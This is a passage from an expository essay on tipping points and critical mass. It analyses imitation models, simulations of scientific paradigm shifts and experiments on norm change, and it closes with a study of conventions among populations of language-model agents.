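| 2.0 | – | Adoption jumps from 17 to 99 percent at F = 0.37 |

At an imitation strength of 1.2, the steepest slope is more than 23 times what it would be without imitation, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent is only four times as fast, because nearly all the extra speed comes around the midpoint. Someone who saw adoption climb from 5 to 15 percent would have little warning of how steep the curve was about to become.

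When J is above 1.25, the population has a tipping point and shows hysteresis. At J = 2, adoption rises gradually to 17 percent as F increases, then jumps to 99 percent at F = 0.37. If F then falls back past 0.37, adoption stays high until F reaches −0.37, where it drops from 83 percent to 1 percent. Between those two values of F, the population can have either low or high adoption. At F = 0, about 3 percent or about 97 percent are adopters, depending on whether the population started with low or high adoption.

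Michard and Bouchaud conclude that diverse populations are less prone to jumps than uniform ones, whereas Granovetter's crowd erupted when its thresholds became more diverse. The formula for thresholds shows that these results are compatible. In this worked case, thresholds have a standard deviation of 1/(2J), so the critical strength corresponds to a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Above that, the population has only one stable state for any F and can't jump. Granovetter's crowd, at 12.2, is far below 40, so it has a low state and a high state, and a small increase in diversity moved it out of the low one.

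### The test on births, phones and applause

Nobody can observe J directly, but the model has a consequence that researchers can check without it. Close to the midpoint, and for J a little below 1.25, the equation in the worked case is approximately

F = (1.25 − J) O + kO³

where k is a positive constant. The slope of O against F peaks at 1/(1.25 − J). It falls to half its peak once O is proportional to the square root of 1.25 − J, and F is then proportional to (1.25 − J) to the power 3/2. So if J goes from 0.4 below the critical strength to 0.1 below it, the peak becomes four times as high and eight times as narrow. In general, peak speed falls as width to the power 2/3. If populations differ only in how diverse they are, and nobody imitates, a peak that is eight times as narrow is eight times as high, and the power is 1.

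Michard and Bouchaud looked for this pattern in the birth rates of 12 European countries from 1950 to 2000, the number of mobile phones in use in five European countries from 1994 to 2003, and recordings of applause dying away after 22 performances at a concert studio in Paris. They rescaled the data so that the total change was the same for every country or performance, calculated the speed of change, and fitted a bell curve to its peak. Then they compared the heights of the peaks with their widths.

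| Data | Sample | Fitted power |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates | 12 countries | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones | 5 countries | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Applause | 17 of 22 recordings | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

These figures come from the body of the paper. Its abstract and conclusion mistakenly swap two of them, giving 0.62 for birth rates and 0.71 for phones. Bouchaud's later review has the same values as the body. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both numbers are close to 2/3.

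All three results are closer to 2/3 than to 1. Bouchaud also reports other researchers' result of 0.55 ± 0.16 for soap sales at a Swiss online supermarket. Another data set, on crime in American states, was not useful because the states had all changed in much the same way.

The samples are small, though, with only five points for phones. If the quoted errors are standard errors, the 95 percent range is about 0.40 to 0.84 for phones and about 0.46 to 0.96 for birth rates. The birth-rate range barely excludes 1. Michard and Bouchaud concede that no single case is particularly impressive and base their argument on the agreement between the three.

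Measurement error could also push the result in the direction Michard and Bouchaud hoped for. They estimated a typical error of 20 percent in each height or width, and random error in the widths flattens a fitted line. If the errors in height and width were independent and the true widths varied by only about 28 percent, a true power of 1 would appear as 2/3. Michard and Bouchaud found that the peaks varied by much more than the fitting error, so measurement error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

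Rescaling creates another difficulty. It gives every country the same total change, so if each peak contained all of that change, its area would be fixed and the power would have to be 1. A power of 2/3 means that narrower peaks contain a smaller share of the total. The model produces this pattern because its curves have long, slow tails, but a birth rate that fell quickly for one reason and then slowly for another would produce it too. Sweden's birth rate even rose again in the late 1980s, which Michard and Bouchaud attribute to government incentives.

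A power of 1 also would not show that people were not imitating each other, because a logistic curve gives a power of exactly 1 even if it comes from pure contagion. The curve's greatest speed is r/4 of the ceiling per year, and it takes 4.4/r years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so the product of the two is 1.1 whatever r is. The test can distinguish threshold-like imitation close to its critical strength from other processes, but not imitation from independent choice in general.

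The phone curves all peaked within a few months of one another in 2000, which could reflect a common push from prices or marketing. Michard and Bouchaud assume that F changed smoothly and at a similar speed everywhere. They argue that a sudden common cause, such as the arrival of the contraceptive pill, can't by itself explain why birth rates fell much more abruptly in some countries than in others. This is reasonable as an argument against a single shock with the same effect everywhere, but countries also differed in their laws, churches and labour markets.

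Applause is Michard and Bouchaud's best case. It is nearly a controlled experiment, and two of the endings were too abrupt for them to measure a width, as the model predicts for strong imitation. Better data on individuals only partly support the model. In *The dynamics of audience applause*, Mann, Faria and colleagues (2013) studied individual audience members at academic presentations. The chance that someone started clapping rose in proportion to the number of people already clapping, wherever those people sat, which looks more like contagion than a threshold. People also influenced each other in stopping, which Michard and Bouchaud had measured, but less strongly.

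A much larger study tested another prediction, that change near the critical point comes in bursts of all sizes. In *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021) analysed 905 million uses of hashtags and similar tags on six platforms, including Twitter, Telegram and Weibo. Burst sizes followed a power law with an exponent close to 9/4, the value for the random-field Ising model, so a burst of 1,000 posts was roughly 180 times rarer than a burst of 100. With the exponent of 3/2 given by a simple contagion model, the larger burst would be only about 32 times rarer. The durations of the bursts did not match the Ising model's exponent, which Notarmuzi and colleagues attribute to known distortions in finite data.

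The random-field model fitted roughly half of their individual series better than simple contagion did, often those on political controversies. Simple contagion did better on the rest, which included much of the talk about music and television. This is stronger evidence than the five phone curves that threshold-like imitation exists on a large scale. But posting a hashtag takes seconds and involves no commitment, whereas taking up a research paradigm can require years of retraining.

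### Matching the magnet to a research community

In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) acknowledge that people are the opposite of the simple units physicists usually study, and that any model of them is a drastic simplification. They also find far more theory than evidence in their field, with many models resting on "vague plausibility arguments". The usefulness of the analogy with phase transitions depends on how well each part of it fits.

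| In the magnet | In a research community | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A spin, up or down | A researcher who has or has not adopted | Many researchers use old and new methods side by side |
| Magnetisation, the order parameter | O, the balance of adopters and holdouts | Publication records offer only proxies |
| Outside field, the control parameter | F, the method's common attraction | It has no natural unit and can change abruptly |
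| Pull between spins | J, imitation strength | It differs from one pair of people to the next |
| Fixed local pulls | Private inclinations | People learn, leave and arrive |
| Temperature | Randomness in decisions | Michard and Bouchaud set it to zero |

*The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* (2015) matches the outside field to the number of people who start the cascade, rather than to the attraction of what they are spreading. Both versions work mathematically, but a forecaster would need different data for each.

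A transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. A piece of iron has so many atoms that the difference hardly matters, but a specialist community may have only a hundred members. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) calculates how much a finite population blurs the transition. In one case, thresholds cluster around 50 percent and a committed group starts the cascade. If the population is infinite, total participation jumps from a quarter to everyone when the committed group passes one ninth of the population.

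In a finite population, the tipping point falls within a band whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. A rough calculation by their method puts the standard deviation of the tipping point at 4 percentage points for 100 people and 0.4 for 10,000. So with 100 people, a starting group of 9 might succeed and one of 13 might fail. These figures are approximate, since Ishikawa and Fontanari found that finite populations approach the theoretical limit exceptionally slowly. For continuous transitions, the band's width is inversely proportional to the cube root of the population instead.

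Small numbers also weaken hysteresis. Bouchaud considers a population of identical people who sometimes choose at random and are stuck in the worse of two states. The time they need to escape by chance grows exponentially with their number, so a small population may escape on its own, while a large one effectively never does.

The model's prediction of hysteresis depends on the assumption that private inclinations stay fixed. Suppose a field adopts a method because F rises, and F then falls back. In the model, researchers keep using the method because everyone else still does. But after ten years, many of the original members have retired, and their successors trained on the new method, so their inclinations differ. The field might keep the method even without imitation. This would look like hysteresis to an outsider, but the cause would be a change in R.

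The model applies only if F changes gradually. If an outside shock suddenly raises F from −1 to +1 in the worked case, adoption goes from 16 to 84 percent even without imitation. In research, a funder's new rule or the free release of an expensive tool might have this effect, as the Admiralty's decision on citrus juice did in the Navy.

**Unequal influence.** In Michard and Bouchaud's model, everyone responds to the average behavior of the whole population. That is reasonable for book sales, which anyone can look up, but less so for scientists who listen mainly to their collaborators and to three or four famous researchers. Granovetter gives the example of a man with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If he gives his friends double weight, and 15 of his 20 friends have joined, he perceives 52.5 percent of the crowd as rioting and joins too.

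If influence is mostly local, a population doesn't have to switch all at once. A small pocket can adopt first, and the change then spreads outwards from its edges. Bouchaud compares this to the growth of a droplet. He suggests that a government could subsidise a useful practice in one place and rely on social pressure to spread it from there. In a research field, the pocket might be a subfield where the new method works especially well. Bouchaud also allows for negative influence, where people avoid what others choose. A scientist who wants credit for being first, for example, has good reason to stay away from a crowded topic.

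### Universality gives a shape but no date

Physicists have a good reason to expect such crude models to work. Near a critical point, very different systems change in the same mathematical way, which physicists call universality. The approximate equation for F and O shows how this arises. Any smooth, symmetrical distribution of inclinations with a single rounded peak leads to the same form, a term in O plus a term in O³, and the power of 2/3 follows from that form alone. The distribution affects only the constants. Some transitions belong to other classes, such as percolation, in which many small clusters of a network (of co-authors, for example) join into a large one. Percolation has its own exponents.

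A forecaster needs the constants, and they are not universal. Replacing the normal distribution in the worked case with a logistic distribution of the same mean and standard deviation lowers the critical imitation strength from 1.25 to 1.10, even though the two bell curves are hard to tell apart by eye. At a strength of 1.2, adoption would rise smoothly in the population with the normal distribution but jump in the one with the logistic distribution.

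The network also affects whether a jump occurs and at what strength. Bouchaud reports that if each person responds only to neighbours on a square grid, the critical strength per neighbour is about 1.56 times the spread of inclinations, compared with about 0.46 times on a three-dimensional grid. On a branching network where everyone has only two or three neighbours, there is no jump at any strength.

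Early researchers studying neighbourhoods in American cities looked for a single share of Black residents at which white residents would leave, and concluded that there was no universal or predictable figure. According to Krueger and colleagues, later studies did find tipping points, but these differed between cities and were associated with racial attitudes that changed over the years. Critical masses in laboratory experiments also vary with the set-up.

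To get a date from the model, a forecaster would need the imitation strength, the distribution of inclinations, the present value of F and the speed at which F is changing, all on the same scale. Nobody has measured these for a research community. Critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, might show that one is close without any of those numbers, but it would not give a date either. The power of 2/3 relates the height of a peak to its width, so it can't be used in advance. Michard and Bouchaud could measure both only because the changes they studied, in births, phone sales and applause, had already happened.

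## Mathematical models of scientific revolutions

In threshold and magnet models, people have two fixed options. But in research, somebody can always propose another idea, and scientists rarely go back to one they have given up. Several modellers have built simulations with these features, including some based directly on Kuhn.

### A community that never goes back

Bornholdt, Jensen and Sneppen (2011), in *Emergence and Decline of Scientific Paradigms*, wanted to explain why paradigms tend to rise fast and decline slowly. In their model, a paradigm is just a number. Each simulated scientist holds one number at a time and never returns to an earlier one. Kondratiuk, Siudem and Hołyst (2011), in *Analytical approach to model of scientific revolutions*, worked out the mathematics for several kinds of network. Each step has two parts:

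- With a small probability α, the innovation rate, a random scientist switches to an idea that nobody has ever held.
- The computer picks a random scientist and one of that scientist's neighbours. If the scientist has never held the neighbour's idea, he or she adopts it with a probability equal to the share of the community that holds it.

For example, a population might contain 100 scientists who all know one another, 90 who hold idea A and 10 who have left it for idea B. If a step pairs an A scientist with a B neighbour, the A scientist converts to B with 10 percent probability. If it pairs a B scientist with an A neighbour, nothing happens, because the B scientist has already held A and cannot return to it.

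When n of N scientists hold B, the chance that a step produces a convert is about

n²(N − n)/N³

The logistic equation has one factor of n, for the chance of meeting an adopter. This model has a second because each meeting is more persuasive when B is more popular. With one adopter among 100 scientists, the next convert takes about 10,000 steps on average, compared with eight when there are 50 adopters. In total, B needs about 15,700 steps to go from 1 follower to 10, but only 1,400 to go from 10 to 90. B's rise would therefore look sudden to someone who first noticed it at 10 percent, after about nine tenths of the time it took to reach 90 followers had passed.

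In the same figures, A slips from 99 followers to 90 over 15,700 steps and then collapses. If innovation is somewhat more frequent, several new ideas draw followers from A at once, and A can shrink a long way before one of them is popular enough to replace it. Bornholdt and colleagues explain this by saying that a truly original idea is hard to develop, while modifications easily erode an existing one.

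If innovation is so rare that each takeover finishes before the next idea appears, a new idea becomes dominant about once every 1/α steps on any network. The waiting time is random and has no memory, so a paradigm that has lasted for ages is no more likely to fall in the next step than one that has just won. The length of a takeover, however, depends heavily on who talks to whom. Kondratiuk and colleagues' formulas give these averages for 100 scientists:

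| Network | Steps for a takeover |
|---|---|
| One central scientist linked to all the others; the idea starts at the centre | 1,000 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 17,400 |
| A ring in which each scientist has two neighbours | 51,800 |
| One central scientist linked to all the others; the idea starts elsewhere | 1,000,000 |

The fastest and slowest takeovers happen on the same network, depending on where the new idea starts. If it starts with the central scientist, its growth follows the logistic curve. If it starts elsewhere, the takeover takes longer, and nearly all the extra time is spent convincing the central scientist. The same rules can therefore produce either logistic growth or a much more abrupt rise.

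Evidence plays no part in these models. In an interview for the news article *Model shows how scientific paradigms rise and fall* (2011), Bornholdt said that the model "does not deal with right and wrong". Kondratiuk and colleagues tested their formulas against simulations, not against the history of any field. The formulas worked for the networks in the table but only roughly for the square grid that Bornholdt and colleagues used.

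When innovation is rare in the model, every new idea eventually wins, because its followers cannot return to the old idea and have no third one to adopt. This looks wrong, since scientists do sometimes try a new approach and go back. Historical evidence that old paradigms fell more often than young ones would also count against the rare-innovation version.

### A limit that moves with the size of the community

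If scientists innovate often enough, no idea stays dominant. Chae, Yook and Kim (2013), in *Phase transitions in Paradigm models*, treated this as a transition from order to disorder and looked for the innovation rate at which it happens. They numbered ideas in order of appearance and defined diversity, Δ, as the standard deviation of the numbers that scientists hold. If everyone innovates and nobody copies, Δ settles at N, the size of the community. Their order parameter is

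m = 1 − Δ/N

which is 1 when everyone holds the same idea and 0 when nobody copies.

In their simulations of the Bornholdt model, m depended only on α^1.1 × N, where α is the innovation rate and N is the number of scientists. The innovation rate at which dominance ends therefore falls roughly as N^(−1/1.1), so making a community ten times as large cuts this limit to about one-eighth. If the limit for 100 scientists were one new idea per 1,000 steps, it would be one per 8,100 steps for 1,000 scientists and one per 66,000 for 10,000.

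A tipping point that shifts with population size is a bigger problem for forecasters than one that blurs in small populations. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's threshold model, the tipping point settles at a fixed value as the population grows, but in the Bornholdt model it keeps falling towards zero, and the transition never gets sharper relative to the limit. A claim that fields fragment once, for example, 5 percent of their members are pursuing their own ideas could therefore be true only for fields of one size.

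The choice of units matters too. Suppose a round is N steps, so each scientist gets one turn on average. Then α is the chance that a given scientist innovates in a round, and αN is the number of new ideas the whole community produces. When N rises tenfold, the limit on α falls eightfold, but the limit on αN rises by only about 23 percent. If the model is right, a forecaster will find a nearly constant limit by counting a field's total output of new ideas, but not by counting new ideas per person.

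Chae and colleagues also built a model in which ideas spread in avalanches. A scientist passes an idea to all neighbours at once, and those neighbours then try to pass it on. In this model, the limit also depends on the network.

| Model | Network | Effect of a tenfold larger community on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bornholdt | Any they tried | Falls about 8.1-fold |
| Avalanches | Square grid | Falls about 8.1-fold |
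| Avalanches | Random links | Falls about 7.4-fold |
| Avalanches | A few scientists with very many links | Falls about 3.1-fold |
| Avalanches | Everyone linked to everyone | No limit: one idea dominates at any α below 1 |

In another of their models, scientists adopt a neighbour's idea only if it is newer than their own by at least C inventions, where C represents how hard it is to switch. In this model, α affects only how long the community takes to settle, and order disappears when C is about as large as N. A high m doesn't prove that one paradigm dominates, because m measures how far apart ideas are in age, not how many scientists share one. If every scientist is linked to every other, m can be close to 1 even though about C different ideas are equally popular.

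A rival model does have a fixed tipping point. De Langhe (2016), in *Towards the discovery of scientific revolutions in scientometric data*, assumed that contributing to a paradigm becomes more valuable as more people work on it, since they can specialise, and less valuable as past work piles up. The value of the next contribution is

(A + 1)^a / (P + 1)

where A is the number of current followers, P is the number of past contributions, and a is the benefit of working together. Scientists see only the followers and contributions in their own neighbourhood. Each one tries to persuade a neighbour in every round. If the neighbour's paradigm is worth 33 and the persuader's is worth 66, the neighbour stays with a probability of 33 percent, converts with 66 percent and starts a new paradigm with 1 percent.

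When the exponent a is below about 6.5, several paradigms coexist. Above that, one paradigm at a time has a near-monopoly, interrupted by short crises. De Langhe found the same tipping point in communities of 2,500, 5,625 and 10,000 scientists. But at a = 6.5, doubling A + 1 makes the next contribution about 90 times as valuable, which seems far too large an increase for any real field.

Truth has no direct role in De Langhe's model either. He did not fit the model to data, but he described how to test it. If the model is right, most fields should be either highly specialised or hardly specialised at all. In specialised fields, dominant paradigms should also collect contributions in a different statistical pattern from short-lived ones. A smooth range of specialisation in citation records would count against the model, unless fields differ in how much specialisation their subject allows.

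### Anomalies, confidence and timing

*Modeling the Dynamics of Scientific Revolutions* (Wittenberg and Sterman, 1992) simulates science as puzzle-solving within paradigms, as Kuhn had described it. The difficulty of a paradigm's next puzzle is the number already solved divided by the paradigm's explanatory power. A more powerful paradigm lets scientists solve more puzzles before they become hard, but every paradigm eventually runs out of easy ones.

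Each paradigm also has a confidence level, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Solving puzzles raises confidence. Confident scientists spend more time on puzzles, are slower to see an unsolved one as an anomaly, and attract recruits, who solve more puzzles. Once the puzzles get hard, anomalies lower confidence, doubtful scientists notice more anomalies, and people leave. A crisis also produces rival paradigms, since scientists who work on anomalies are the most likely to invent one. Each new paradigm starts with five followers and a confidence of 0.5.

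In one simulation run, all paradigms had the same explanatory power. Paradigm 15 appeared in year 1039 and paradigm 16 just over three years later. By 1045 paradigm 16 had more followers, but paradigm 15's followers had had more time to solve puzzles and were more confident. By 1105 paradigm 15 dominated the field and paradigm 16 had declined. In another run, a new paradigm about twice as powerful as the dominant one failed because it appeared too early, while scientists were still satisfied, but a less powerful one that appeared later succeeded.

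Sterman and Wittenberg (1993), in *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*, pooled 57 runs of 2,000 simulated years each. Of 1,026 new paradigms, 350 became dominant. They then fitted an equation that predicts a paradigm's chances from the situation at its launch. For a paradigm of average explanatory power, it gives:

| Confidence in the dominant paradigm | No other challengers | One other | Two others |
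|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 48% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 17% | 1% |

Explanatory power (C) made little difference to a new paradigm's chance of success. With confidence in the old paradigm at 0.8 and no other challengers, raising C from 100 to the maximum of 800 increased that chance only from 42 to 54 percent, and the effect was not statistically significant. The equation predicted the outcome correctly for 83 percent of paradigms, whereas predicting failure every time would have been right for 66 percent.

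Sterman and Wittenberg attribute this result to the feedback between confidence, progress and recruitment, and report that it is not very sensitive to the model's settings. But it follows partly from their formula for puzzle difficulty. In the model, a new paradigm has solved almost nothing, so its puzzles are easy whatever its explanatory power, and a better paradigm has little chance to show its quality early on. Real new paradigms sometimes do show it early, as Fresnel's wave theory of light did when an experiment confirmed the bright spot it predicted in the shadow of a disc.

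In this simulation, explanatory power had more influence on how long a winning paradigm lasted, though timing also mattered. Paradigms launched when confidence in the old one was below about 0.4 gained followers quickly but often died out early, because their many recruits reached the hard puzzles before agreeing on methods. Those that survived a launch when confidence in the old paradigm was high tended to last longer.

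None of these papers fits the simulation to historical records, so the percentages in the table are not odds for any real field. Historians could challenge the model by showing that newcomers defeat confident paradigms as often as they defeat those in crisis, but they would need records of the newcomers that failed. They could also test the effect of age. In this simulation, a paradigm becomes more vulnerable as its easy puzzles run out, so it can be "due" for replacement, which is impossible in the Bornholdt model when innovation is rare.

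### Fields that form without discoveries

Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Science*, modelled how disciplines emerge from collaboration alone. Their simulation starts with one author and one paper, and each step adds another paper. The new paper's first author finds coauthors by moving through the network of past collaborations, favouring people who have written many papers together. The simulation periodically checks whether a discipline's authors form two groups that collaborate more within themselves than with each other. If so, the smaller group becomes a new discipline. Two disciplines merge if the collaboration between them is strong enough.

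Unlike the other modellers, Sun and colleagues compared their results with real data. They used a database of nanotechnology papers, a website where users label authors by discipline, and another where users tag papers. They adjusted three settings to fit each data set: how often new authors arrive, how many coauthors papers have, and how often disciplines split or merge. The model reproduced five of six distributions well, including the numbers of papers per author and authors per discipline. It did less well on disciplines per author, because it produced too many authors who worked in many fields.

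This supports the role of social interaction less strongly than Sun and colleagues think, because all six distributions are snapshots that show how large disciplines are, but not when or how fast they formed. A model in which discoveries create fields might match them equally well. The result is more useful as what Sun and colleagues call a "purely social baseline". Evidence that a discovery created a field should include something this model cannot produce, such as a field whose members took up a new problem first and only later began to work together.

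### What a simple model can prove

The usual defence of such models is that they show which mechanisms are enough to produce a pattern. Sterman and Wittenberg admit that theirs is not a correct or complete account of science, but they point out that Kuhn could not calculate whether the causes he described would lead to the revolutions he described, and that writing equations exposes hidden assumptions. Leydesdorff (2015), in *Can intellectual processes in the sciences also be simulated?*, traces a stronger version of this defence to the modeller Joshua Epstein, who held that nobody has explained a social phenomenon until they have "grown" it in a simulation of individuals.

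The defence is reasonable but limited. Copying and a refusal to return to old paradigms are enough to produce a series of sudden takeovers, so such a series is not evidence that each new paradigm was better than the last. But as with S-curves, the cause can't be inferred from the pattern, because copying in Bornholdt's model, specialisation in De Langhe's and anomalies in Wittenberg and Sterman's all produce a succession of dominant paradigms.

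Leydesdorff objects that simulations of this kind, including Sun and colleagues', reduce the intellectual content of science to the beliefs and social ties of scientists. Other modellers give truth a larger role. In *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (Balietti, Mäs and Helbing, 2015), scientists receive signals from the correct answer as well as pressure from their peers, and splitting into rival schools severely limits progress. *The Underlying Social Dynamics of Paradigm Shifts* assumes that the new paradigm performs better but that switching to it is costly.

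Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, modelled what happens when senior scientists favour candidates for promotion who share their paradigm. In their model, unbiased scientists always reach the truth eventually, even with little evidence, but a field with biased promotions may never reach it if strong evidence is lacking. A forecaster who expects the better method to win is therefore assuming something about the quality of the field's evidence and how its professors are chosen, and people can investigate both without a simulation.

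## Laboratory experiments on critical mass

A simulation cannot show whether real groups have a critical mass, because the programmer chooses how the simulated people influence one another. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the size of a minority and keep everything else the same, which is close to impossible in a real society but fairly easy in an online game.

### A new name for a face

For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round, the computer paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. They each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw their partner's answer, but not who the partner was.

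Every group soon settled on a single name. Then the researchers' confederates, who seemed to be ordinary players, all began typing the same new name, such as "Mary", and kept doing so until the end. The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, this committed minority made up less than 25 percent of one group and 25 to 31 percent of the other.

In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In every group with a larger minority, most of the other players adopted it. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent converted between 72 and 100 percent of the others, and a minority of 31 percent converted everyone. In one pair, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

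The experiment had only ten groups, but the minority succeeded in all five groups where it was larger and in none of the other five. If the size of the minority made no difference, the chance of the five successes falling in exactly those groups would be 1 in 252. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the critical mass for this game probably lies between the two.

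### Why the critical mass depends on memory

Before the experiment, Centola and colleagues predicted a critical mass of about 25 percent from a simple model, in which each player remembers the last M answers and uses the most common name among them. If a quarter of the population always says "Mary", a player who remembers five answers will have heard "Mary" in at least three of them about 10 percent of the time, and will then switch. The chance of hearing a majority for "Mary" falls to 2.4 percent for a player who remembers 13 answers, and to less than one in ten million for one who remembers 101.

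These accidental converts say "Mary" to other people, who may then switch too. Short memories produce more converts, so a smaller minority is enough to change the convention. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the critical mass was 24 percent for a memory of 12 answers and about 40 percent for a memory of 100. They had estimated the memory of 12 from earlier games on the same website, and a memory of about that length correctly predicted 80 percent of players' choices. But they describe 12 as a lower bound, and a longer memory would raise the predicted critical mass.

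This is one reason Centola and colleagues deny that 25 percent is a universal value. Another is that the two names in the game were equally good. When they made the new option worth twice as much as the old one in their simulations, a committed minority of less than 10 percent could get the group to adopt it.

Whether a minority succeeds also depends on the time available, so a predicted critical mass is incomplete without a time limit. In the model, any committed minority eventually wins, because its members never give up and everyone else can be converted, but this takes extremely long below the critical mass. Even a large minority can fail over a short period. In a simulated population of 1,000, a minority of 50 percent had not converted everyone after 20 rounds. For comparison, the experimental trials lasted about 45 rounds on average.

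### When change is worth having but costly to start

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups that have a good reason to change. Their 1,020 participants, all students in San Diego, formed 54 societies, most with 20 members, under nine conditions. In each round, the computer paired participants at random and each chose blue or green.

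At first everyone earned more from choosing blue, and blue became the norm, but preferences then shifted. According to an early draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017), anyone who still preferred blue had a 10 percent chance each round of switching permanently to preferring green. The players knew this rule, so they knew roughly what everyone else wanted. On average, a majority preferred green by round 8, and more than 90 percent did by round 24 of 31.

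Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first person to choose green paid the most.

Suppose a player now prefers green. Let b be the benefit of choosing green rather than blue, p the maximum penalty for standing out, and q the share of the other players who choose green. If she chooses green, she meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and pays p(1 − q), so her expected penalty is p(1 − q)². If she chooses blue, her expected penalty is pq², but she gives up b. Choosing green is better when

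b > p(1 − q)² − pq² = p(1 − 2q)

which is the same as

q > 0.5 − 0.5 b/p

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold, the share choosing green above which everyone who prefers green gains by switching immediately. In the baseline condition, b was 10 points and each of the 19 other players could add 4 points to the penalty, so p was 76 and the threshold was 43 percent. Andreoni and colleagues lowered the threshold by raising the benefit in one condition and cutting the penalty in another. In a further condition, they let players set the penalty themselves.

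| Condition | b | p | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 76 | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30 | 76 | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 10 | 19 | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 10 | Varied | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

Below the threshold, a player who switches loses money in that round, so she needs to believe that her example will help. If she expects it to bring the change forward by γ rounds, her personal threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p, and she is willing to go first if this is zero or less. That requires a γ of at least 6.6 rounds in the baseline, but only 1.5 with the higher benefit. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that γ had a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. On those figures, only about one player in 200 would go first in the baseline, compared with more than half with the higher benefit.

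The model predicted that societies would change if the tipping threshold was below about 35 percent and would otherwise stay with blue. It was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the table, or 96 percent. The exception had a threshold of 23 percent but did not change.

That success rate is less impressive than it sounds. The fixed thresholds were far apart, so any cut-off between 30 and 43 percent would have done equally well on the 18 societies that had them. It also covers only four of the nine conditions. In the other five, the threshold stayed at 43 percent, but Andreoni and colleagues changed something else:

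| Change to the baseline | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|
| A poll on which colour people preferred | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 4 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for early supporters of the winning colour | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on what others chose | 1 of 6 |

In total, 16 of these 30 societies changed, although a forecast based only on the tipping threshold would have predicted no change in any of them. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations. The poll showed people who preferred green that others would probably follow them, but it didn't change the benefit or the penalty.

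Players who could set the penalty for a mismatch themselves set it too high. They raised it as the game went on, especially after losing money to a mismatch, and as a result five of the six societies stayed with a colour that hardly anyone still preferred. Andreoni and colleagues think the players were trying to avoid the cost of a transition.

The thresholds of 43 and 23 percent are not directly comparable with the 25 percent in Centola's naming game. Neither name was better in that game, so b was zero and the same formula gives a threshold of 50 percent. A committed minority of 25 percent was enough because players judged the group by the dozen or so answers they remembered, and some players switched by accident.

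### From 10 to 43 percent, and beyond

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, combined results from simulations, experiments and historical records. They found critical masses between 10 and 43 percent, with an average of about 25 percent. Part of the agreement with Centola's figure comes from how they measured critical mass, so the average supports his figure less strongly than it appears to.

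Everall and colleagues measured critical mass as the share of adopters at the moment when adoption was accelerating fastest. Every logistic curve has such a moment, even though it has no tipping point. Its acceleration is proportional to u(1 − u)(1 − 2u), where u is the fraction of the ceiling reached, and is greatest at u = 0.21. If an innovation spread to everyone by simple contagion, this method would therefore give a critical mass of 21 percent, whatever the speed of adoption. The average across all their results, including cases where the new behaviour never won a majority, was also 21 percent.

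The synthesis also includes both experiments above, so it isn't independent of them. The average of 25 percent covers only cases that ended with a majority, so it can't show how often a minority of that size fails. Everall and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and call the acceleration measure a first approximation. They also warn that a common critical mass across settings "is thus not guaranteed".

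Some populations may have no critical mass below 50 percent, and one reason is group identity. Everall and colleagues review an online experiment from around the time of the 2020 US election, in which people earned money by coordinating their choices and then faced pressure to change to a new norm. Some saw neutral labels on the choices and others saw partisan images. Everall and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that when a behaviour has strong ties to group identity, a new norm may fail to spread even after an outside intervention.

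Polarisation is another obstacle. Everall and colleagues discuss a survey that asked 4,086 Americans what share of others would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves. Many would either support it or refuse to, whatever others did. In such a population, the enthusiasts are easy to win over, but their example doesn't persuade the firm opponents. People with moderate thresholds may therefore be a better target for a campaign than the most eager.

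The range is wider still in a version of the naming game played by AI language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up populations of 24 or 48 copies of the same model. The copies met in random pairs and chose between the letters Q and M, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each had a record of its last few interactions. Once a population had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always chose the other letter.

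| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

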